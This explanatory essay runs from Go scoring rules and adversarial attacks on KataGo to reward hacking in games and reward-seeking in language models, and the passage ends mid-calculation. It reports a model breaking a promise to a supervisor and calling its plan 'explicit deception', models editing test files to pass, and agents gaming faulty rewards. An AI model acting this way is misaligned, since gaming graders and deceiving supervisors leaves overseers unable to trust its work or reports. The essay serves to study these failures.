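Suppose a game on a 9-by-9 board ends with no dead stones on it, and nobody passed before the end.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Stones on the board | 22 | 21 |
| Surrounded empty points | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 42 | 39 |

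Area scoring, which China uses, counts a player's stones and surrounded points together, so Black leads by 3. Territory scoring, which Japan uses, counts surrounded points and prisoners, meaning the opposing stones that a player has captured. If Black has played $m_B$ stones and White $m_W$, any stones missing from the board are prisoners, and Black's lead is

$$\big[20 + (m_W - 21)\big] - \big[18 + (m_B - 22)\big] = 3 - (m_B - m_W).$$

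If both players made 22 moves, Black has one prisoner and leads by 3. If Black made 22 moves and White 21, there are no prisoners and Black leads by 2. *Comparison of some Go rules* notes that the two methods usually agree to within a point and leaves the proof to the reader. For games like this one, the agreement follows from the formula, because players who alternate can differ by at most one move.

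White also receives some points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. If komi is 2.5 and Black made the extra move, Black wins by half a point under area scoring but loses by half a point under territory scoring, even though the players agree on the status of every stone.

The same thing can happen with ordinary komi, which is 7.5 in China and 6.5 in Japan. If Black leads by 7 before komi on a full 19-by-19 board and both players have made the same number of moves, Black loses under Chinese rules and wins under Japanese rules. The American Go Association's *The Rules of Go* describes at least five sets of rules as "all yielding the same result", which is true of most games but not all. Go Magic's *Exploring the Intricacies of Go Through Its Global Rule Sets* discusses professional games in which the choice of rules changed the outcome.

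According to the Go server KGS, the American rules make the two counts always agree. A player who passes hands over a stone as a prisoner, and White has to pass last. In the example where Black made the extra move, White passes twice and Black once, which raises Black's territory lead from 2 to 3.

An older Chinese rule can change the count by more than a point. The British Go Association's *In the Dark?* explains that the winner was originally whoever could legally put more stones on the board. Players had to leave two eyes empty in each group, which in effect lowered their score by two points per group. If Black has two groups in the example and White has one, Black's lead falls from 3 to 1, and White wins after komi.

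These choices fit Lewis's idea of a convention well. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* records that British tournaments mostly used Japanese rules, often with a komi of 6 or 6.5, until the association adopted the American rules with a komi of 7.5 in late 2007. The game players played after the change was still recognisably the same.

### Predicting who will own each point

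KataGo is an open-source Go engine that learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero does. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo, unlike AlphaZero, also learns to predict the final margin and the owner of every point. For each point $l$ and player $p$, let $o(l,p)$ be 1 if $p$ owns the point at the end, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. With $\hat o$ as the network's prediction, the ownership loss is

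$$-w_o \sum_{l} \sum_{p} o(l,p) \log \hat o(l,p),$$

where $w_o$ sets how much this loss counts. Two further losses train the prediction of the margin. One rewards getting it exactly right, and the other rewards being close.

Wu explains that predicting ownership helps because the result of a game alone contains very little information. If the engine loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. The training loss on ownership is large at exactly the points the engine got wrong.

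Wu measured the gain by training a version without the ownership and margin predictions. After about two days' worth of computation, it had an Elo rating of 1139, compared with 1329 for the full version. At that gap, the stronger side should score about 75%. The version without the predictions took 1.65 times as long as the full version to reach 1139. Wu removed six components in separate runs, and removing these predictions made the largest difference. But Wu removed both predictions together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting ownership. It also doesn't show whether an engine trained only on results would develop a similar map of the board by itself.

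KataGo also receives some of the rules as input. In 2019 these were komi, whether a player may capture their own stones, and which version of the ko rule (which prevents endless cycles of recapture) applies. Version 1.3 later added territory scoring, using formal rules close to the Japanese ones.

An engine needs more information about the final score when komi changes from game to game. If $M$ is Black's final lead before komi, the probability that Black wins with a komi of $k$ is $P(M > k)$. To give the correct probability for every $k$, the engine needs the probability of every possible margin. Similarly, an agent in the 36-pixel game needed more information when it might face more than one score. In Wu's training runs, komi was usually within a few points of 7, with occasional extreme values, so training mostly rewarded judging close games precisely.

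### Is ownership the shared summary?

Now let $o_l$ be $+1$ for a point that Black owns, $-1$ for one that White owns and 0 for one that they share or that neither owns. If $g_B$ and $g_W$ are the numbers of living groups, the three leads in the 9-by-9 example are

$$\text{area} = \sum_l o_l, \qquad \text{territory} = \sum_l o_l - (m_B - m_W), \qquad \text{old Chinese} = \sum_l o_l - 2(g_B - g_W).$$

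All three contain the same sum over the ownership map and differ only in what they subtract. The map is therefore a good candidate for the summary that the rules share. It isn't quite sufficient, because it doesn't record how many moves each player made.

The map of who owns each point also fits Wentworth and Lorell's conditions better than the winner does. Suppose two pairs of strong players separately finish a game from the same nearly finished position. Ownership of each point can be read from either final board, so it is redundant across the two games, and any variable that mediates between them must determine it. Ownership alone doesn't mediate between them, because the boards also share the starting stones. The winner also depends on komi, which may not be recoverable from either board.

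The total score is less arbitrary than the winner. It is a coarsening of the ownership map, so it is also redundant, and most rules give the same total to within about a point. The small differences between rules are arbitrary, and so is the komi, which determines whether a given margin is a win or a loss. Neither changes who wins a game that Black leads by 40 points.

Ownership maps are also useful for studying human games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position by trying out extra moves and recording how much KataGo's map changes. The measure hardly changed when KataGo searched ten times as much, which is good evidence that it is stable. But every map came from KataGo, so the result doesn't show whether different learners agree.

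Wu's engine also aims at the margin to some extent. Its search maximizes

$$\operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right),$$

where $x$ is the final margin after komi, $x_0$ is the margin predicted when the search starts, $b$ is the width of the board and $c$ was 0.4 for most of the training. On a full board, finishing ten points better than predicted adds about 0.12, while turning a loss into a win adds 2. Wu included the second term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for games in which the weaker player gets a head start. Setting $c$ to zero would give an engine that could predict the margin equally well but didn't try to increase it.

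### Passing too early

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training other programs solely to beat it. These programs played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how its network would respond to any position.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended.

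The matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* describes as short, precise and close to the Chinese rules. Under these rules, players don't have to agree on which stones are dead. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour.

In the 9-by-9 example, whether dead stones are removed can change the winner. Suppose 12 of Black's 20 surrounded points form a single region. White puts a hopeless stone there, and both players pass. Human players would remove the stone, and Black would still lead by 42 to 39. Under the basic Tromp-Taylor rules, the stone counts for White and the other 11 points in the region count for neither player, so White leads by 40 to 30. Black could have prevented this by capturing the stone before passing.

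KataGo made this mistake on a much larger scale. It passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

This can fairly be called a clash of conventions, because the same final board has different winners under human and computer rules, even though the players could capture the same stones under both. Wang and colleagues confirmed that passing was the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves elsewhere. The modified engine was about as strong as before and won every game against this attacker.

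However, KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and received as input, and Wang and colleagues had turned off its optional features for human play. Its loss therefore can't be explained by it playing by human rules. KataGo's developer estimated that a few percent of its training games used essentially these rules, rising to perhaps 10% or 20%. The attacker's own network predicted the final margins to within about two points, so the rules weren't too hard to learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that the positions were very unlike those in KataGo's training. KataGo's prediction fits a game in which it goes on to capture the scattered stones, and didn't account for passing ending the game first.

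A little search was enough to stop the attack. Its best version won 88% of games when KataGo examined 8 positions per move, but none when KataGo examined 32 or more.

The ban on passing introduced a different weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. In one such position, KataGo could have passed and won by 8.5 points, but the ban forced it to play there and it lost by 25.5.

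### Groups that form a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early. This attacker starts by building a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of its own stones, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

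This attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo's results improved only slowly as it searched more. The attack still won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Against the original KataGo, which didn't have the ban on passing, the attack won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion positions.

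The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and a novice on the research team beat it. But people can learn its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot, and also won after giving the bot nine free moves at the start.

KataGo loses these games under every scoring rule. Its ring of stones is captured whichever rules are used, and anyone can check the result by watching the capture. KataGo misjudged whether the ring was alive or dead, and the ownership map and all the score totals depend on that judgment.

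Wang and colleagues isolated the mistake by comparing nearly identical positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves, the number of liberties and the status of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently, so something about the ring was affecting their evaluations when it should have been irrelevant.

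David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested how this could happen. Information about liberties may pass from stone to stone through the network's layers. In an ordinary group it eventually reaches an end, but in a ring it can keep circulating, and the network may count the same liberties again on each circuit. A ring with four liberties would seem to have twelve after three circuits, which would make it look very safe. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of the network's 26th layer that responded strongly to rings, but they didn't edit those parts, so Wu's explanation remains a hypothesis.

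KataGo's concept of a living group seemed to match the human one because ring-shaped groups are very rare in normal play. Similarly, the image classifiers in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* seemed to see as humans do until someone altered the photographs. Researchers using a probe trained on ordinary games could have concluded that KataGo judges life and death almost perfectly, and missed the difference between its concept and the human one.

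Other Go engines had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two engines that the best humans almost never beat. The engines had therefore converged partly on the same mistake, so their agreement was poor evidence that their shared concept was the one the rules of Go support.

### Attempts to repair the concept

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, initially about 0.08%, started from positions with rings. The change worked well against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

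*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
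|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, adapted attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But the engines didn't learn a general concept from their extra practice. The rings in successive rounds differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the engines had to learn to resist each new one.

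In the first attack in the table, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it will capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This isn't another mistake caused by differing conventions, because giving away the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without that rule, and the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

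The vision transformer is the most informative case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It can relate distant points directly, so it might have avoided the mistake if the cause were passing information between neighbouring points. It still lost to the same kind of attack, and it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker even when it examined 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which an engine meets only opponents that share its blind spots, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The failure survived a change of architecture, so surviving such a change doesn't guarantee that a concept comes from the structure of the game.

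In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed attacks on KataGo among the known flaws of engines trained this way. The study examines programs that prove whether a group can live, and analyses 83 solved problems on full-sized boards. The programs work through the possible replies to each move, and keep the search manageable by ignoring moves in parts of the board that can't affect the group. Such a proof settles the status of one group in one position, whichever scoring rule the players use.

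## Points and coins in video games

In Go, the usual scoring rules all count roughly the same thing, which is how much of the board each player holds. The designers of a video game can award points for anything, much as Harwood could invent any score for the 36-pixel board. They can also double the points for a target without changing how anything in the game moves. How a learner interprets such a score depends on which of three things people mean by "the score".

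### Digits, memory and reward

An Atari 2600 game shows its score as digits on the screen and keeps it as a number in the console's 128 bytes of memory. Researchers who train an agent on the game choose a reward, the quantity that training pushes the agent to increase. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which describes software for training agents on these games, the reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next.

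OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) introduced a platform that included Flash web games. These games store their scores in too many ways for a program to look them up in memory, so OpenAI used a neural network to read the digits off the screen and gave the result to the agent as its reward.

The reward can differ from the score in size. Because some games award far more points than others, the agent in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) received a reward of 1 for any gain and −1 for any loss. When rewards are clipped this way, hitting two targets worth 10 points each earns more reward than hitting one worth 500. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that clipping is often acceptable in practice but isn't the same as optimizing the original score.

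A game may store more than one copy of a number in memory. In Pong, for example, *HackAtari* (2024) found the position of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells.

### How easily a probe can read the score

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated source code to work out what the memory cells of 22 games stand for. This gave them 308 labelled variables, including scores, clocks, lives and the positions of objects. They trained several networks on game frames without reward, froze them, and fitted linear probes for each variable.

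Their method, ST-DIM, trains a network to recognise which frames follow one another, comparing small patches of the screen as well as whole frames. The table compares ST-DIM with an untrained network and with one trained to predict the next frame's pixels. The scores are F1 scores, and a perfect probe would get 1. The frames come from random play.

| Kind of variable | Untrained | Pixel prediction | ST-DIM |
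|---|---|---|---|
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Position of enemies and other large objects | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Position of balls, missiles and other small objects | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Probes could read the displays much more easily than the positions of objects, but most of that difference existed before training. Training with ST-DIM improved on the untrained network by 0.29 for displays and 0.32 for small objects. Digits are easy to read because designers draw them clearly and keep them in one place, so even random weights preserve much of the information. The high figure for displays is therefore weak evidence that networks learn to prioritize scores, especially since it also covers clocks and lives.

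Anand and colleagues' results for the game Boxing suggest that, for networks given the same kind of screen, the training task strongly affects which variables they represent. The screen shows a clock, and a network can tell which frames follow one another from the clock alone. A version of ST-DIM that compared only whole frames scored 0.81 for the clock but at most 0.17 for the boxers' coordinates. The network that predicted pixels scored 0.27 for the clock and 0.42 to 0.54 for the coordinates. The clock's digits cover few pixels, so errors in them added little to this network's training loss, as with MuZero's decoder. Full ST-DIM captured both the clock and the coordinates fairly well.

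Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained on reward. The probes' average F1 score was 0.27 on these agents, compared with 0.38 on an untrained network. In Pong the F1 score was only 0.09, although an agent trained this way averaged the maximum game score of 21. The probes had probably missed information that the agent had recoded. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't report results for the game score separately, so it is unclear whether agents trained on points keep track of their total.

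### What networks use the display for

A network may also use the score display without using the number it shows. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games from the last four frames. They then blurred parts of the screen to see which affected the predictions. The score display mattered most in the submarine game Seaquest, while the ball mattered most in Breakout.

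The difference came from timing. Seaquest updates its score display at the moment the agent receives the reward, so a network can predict the reward by noticing that the digits have changed, without reading them. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predictions became much noisier in Seaquest, where the network had relied on the digits, but stayed the same in Breakout, where it had relied on events in the game.

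Agents can also use the display as a clock. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and rewarded them for moving right, not for the game's score. Maps of which pixels most affected the agents' choices still highlighted the scoreboard and timer, along with background objects such as clouds. The timer is useful because it shows how far through a familiar level the agent is likely to be.

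Saliency maps can mislead. In the Atari game Amidar, they suggested that enemies near the player mattered more to an agent, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) moved the enemies and found that distance had at best a very weak effect.

Song and colleagues have better evidence from changing what the agent could see. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, presumably by learning when to press each button. When they trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. The improvement was modest, and the agents still did far worse than on the levels they knew. The scoreboard was one of several things that helped agents memorise levels.

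### The boat that kept circling

In the Sonic experiments, the reward at least matched what players try to do. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat racing game, CoastRunners, where it didn't. Most people try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

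The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

In an example with invented numbers, a boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race. If the course has 100 targets worth 10 points each, a perfect race earns 1,000 points and then ends. If a ten-second lap of the lagoon earns 30 points, the circling boat passes that total after 34 laps, or just under six minutes. With a bonus for finishing, the boat would have to circle for longer to score more.

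*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) warns that Atari agents can also get stuck collecting small rewards in a loop, though it still uses the score as its measure because others did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed near the entrance killing monsters, although the aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon. In StarCraft II, agents rewarded for causing damage let the enemy's shields recharge so that they could damage them again.

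A learned reward can create the same kind of loop. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which the agent stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely. The learned reward gave credit for reaching that rung, presumably because points usually followed.

In another NetHack case, a program judged success by what appeared on the screen rather than by the state of the game. An agent had to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. It was credited with success in 40% of attempts, but it had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. During hallucinations, monsters change their appearance at random, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The program counted this as a success because it checked only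 for the Oracle's symbol beside the agent. Checking which character was really there would have given the right answer.

These cases show which behaviour the reward favoured, but not what the agents were aiming at. The boat might have been pursuing points, or it might have learned to circle in that lagoon. To find out, one could stop the targets from giving points, without further training, and see whether the boat looked for other targets. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

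### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun allows a cleaner test of what an agent is aiming at. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this simple platform game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

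An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident, so getting the coin in many levels doesn't show that an agent has even partly learned the goal. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that ignored it. The small difference could be because the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

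Langosco and colleagues also separately examined the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, and its actor, which chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times the agent got there. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to assign value to the coin.

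Colour, like position, can take the place of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training levels had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

### Why the two failures need different repairs

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, so either position could be inferred from the other. The agent earned the same reward whether it learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. Which one it learned depended on its architecture and training process, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

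In the boat race, points and finishing were easy to tell apart, because the boat could collect plenty of points without finishing. But the boat was rewarded only for points, so nothing in training indicated that finishing mattered. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, in which an agent scores well on a badly specified reward while doing something its designers didn't want, from that of the CoinRun agent, which scored badly on the reward it had trained on.

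With more varied race courses and the same points, the boat would probably have learned to find more lagoons. To fix its behaviour, OpenAI would have had to change the reward or add other information, such as human demonstrations. CoinRun's reward was already correct, so the agent only needed training levels with the coin somewhere else.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced agents' tendency to ignore it. An agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55% of such levels, so it would have lost only about 0.9% of the available reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

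### How much variation is enough?

The 2% figure doesn't hold in every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute. In one maze, a mouse has to find cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the substitute was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough for the mouse to learn the intended goal.

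They also proved that training may not teach the intended goal if too few levels separate it from the substitute. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels separate the two goals. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training only gets the agent to within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha \le \epsilon$, it may produce an agent that pursues the substitute.

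Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of an agent with policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so a program that looks for high-regret levels will show the mouse more levels where its habit fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based methods in three games. In the corner maze, every method worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. The best method worked in all three games even when the share was one in 100,000.

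That version needed the best possible result for each level, which is rarely known outside simple games. In a game with keys and chests, a version that estimated it from the agent's own attempts did worse than ordinary training. The methods also need some levels that separate the goals, or a way to create them, and a reward that is correct in those levels. They wouldn't have helped with the boat race, because regret measured in points would have trained the boat to circle more efficiently.

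Sometimes later rewards separate the variables. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to play Minecraft with a reward for obtaining certain items. Through a glitch, an agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it and still get the reward. An agent that did this with a crafting table couldn't go on to make a pickaxe, because it had no real table. Another agent, which started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human games, avoided this problem. Once an agent could reliably make the more advanced tools, real items led to more reward than fake ones, so it had a reason to stop using the glitch.

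Telling an agent its goal doesn't always remove the substitute either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model in small grid worlds, with instructions that stated the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and when one of two paths contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The paper suggests that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it picked up useless keys for much the same reason that the CoinRun agent went to the end of the level, since both actions had usually been the right thing to do.

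## Winning and the grader's mark in language models trained with rewards

The agents in CoinRun and the boat race each had one game and one source of reward. Developers train language models on many kinds of task, each with its own grader (a program or second model that marks the answers). One grader compares a number with an answer key, and another runs unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for certain inputs. Training makes the model more likely to give answers that get high marks.

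A grader's mark is a task variable, much like a score, but every training task has one, whereas checkmate occurs only in chess. A model might therefore learn the goal "whatever the grader rewards" more easily than the aim of any single task.

### What the tasks have in common

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect capable models to have a concept of the grader. They describe the grader, the user and the developer as "natural abstractions that any capably trained model has strong reason to represent".

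That is plausible, but marks from different tasks share very little. You can't tell from the mark on an arithmetic problem which unit tests a coding grader will run, so the details of grading aren't redundant across tasks. The method of working out what the grader will check and then satisfying that check does carry over. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the study, writes that there isn't always a single conceptual grader, but that in enough environments models do reason about a literal "grader" and search for it.

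A bigger problem for the argument is that "do what the user asked" is as general a rule as "do what the grader rewards". Almost every task comes from someone who wanted something, and the prompt usually states what they wanted, while the grader may be hidden. If the graders are accurate, both rules lead to the same answers and marks, so training doesn't favour either.

Real graders make mistakes. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes (attempts at a task), and the grader's mark differs from the one intended in 5% of them. Those 500 episodes distinguish doing the task as intended from getting a good mark, and they all push the model towards getting a good mark, because that is what training rewards. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, so moving the coin in just 2% of levels helped agents learn the intended goal.

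But 500 episodes may not be enough, because a model that always followed the intention could still earn full marks in the other 9,500, for an average of at least 0.95 out of 1. By the argument that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for mazes, training that gets only to within 0.05 of the best possible average may produce either kind of model.

The reason the grader and the intention differ also matters. If the grader makes random mistakes, nobody can predict them, so following the intention remains the best way to earn marks. If all 500 cases come from one fault, such as test files that the model can edit, one bad habit is enough to exploit it. General reasoning about the grader is most useful when the grader has many different faults that the model can predict.

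### Teaching models what the grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues tested which rule a model follows by changing its beliefs about the grader while keeping the tasks the same. They trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. They did this instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

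For example, one copy's documents describe an OpenAI code grader that gives higher marks for double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. None of the documents shows a model acting on a preference, so the copies can't simply imitate what they read. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has a feature $f$, such as double quotation marks, then the measure is

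$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the developer $D$ prefers the alternative. In the second, their preferences are swapped. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference rather than the developer's.

The documents have to describe preferences that conflict. In early trials, they described only one party's preference at a time. A model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. A model that aimed to please users could similarly assume that users shared the grader's preference.

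The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of the model from each stage, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and two directions of conflict. Across 14 coding tests, copies from later stages sided more with the grader on average, while results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others.

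Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
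|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken promises at about the same rate before reading the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. It nearly stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but learning that the leadership demanded honesty made little difference. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

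Some of the model's written reasoning describes the conflict explicitly. In one attempt it wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and that unit tests would probably decide its mark, called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives a simpler case in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked out these examples, which therefore don't show how common such reasoning is.

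### How far to trust the result

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training may not have fully removed that lean. A constant lean towards the grader could distort the result for any one model, but it wouldn't explain why the lean grew during o3's training.

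Another check used models from the nonprofit Redwood Research that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On one style feature, this training raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for another open model, Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way to cheat had apparently made the models, especially gpt-oss-120b, more responsive to graders in general.

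The main finding still comes from a single training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore not always make models follow graders more. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that failing to find the effect in a new model could mean the documents didn't work.

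The method also can't show whether a model values the mark for its own sake. A model that sought its grader's approval to avoid having its other goals modified would behave the same way in these tests.

### Why more varied training might favour the grader

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. They hope such measurements will help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

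Two other papers help explain how a trait spreads. Both use GRPO, a training method in which a model answers the same question several times and each answer's advantage depends on how far its reward is above the group's average. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of answers and has an average advantage of $\bar A$ gains

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A$$

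in log-weight from each batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. At the same average advantage, a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers gets only a fiftieth of the push of one that appears in half of them.

Training can strengthen a model's habit of reasoning about its grader even if the habit doesn't itself earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a trait that has no effect on reward but tends to occur in good answers, and finds that it spreads along with them. The trait can't spread if no answer shows it to begin with, so a model has to reason about its grader at least occasionally before training can strengthen the habit.

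The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from *Physics of RL*, a post that explores it with a toy mathematical model. The toy model divides a language model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and lets practice in one environment improve performance in others. Suppose a model has 100 units of practice in total, and a general skill transfers at a rate of 10%. The numbers are invented. With one environment, a general skill and a purely local one both get 100 units. With 100 environments, the local skill gets one unit in each, while the general skill gets

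$$1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$$

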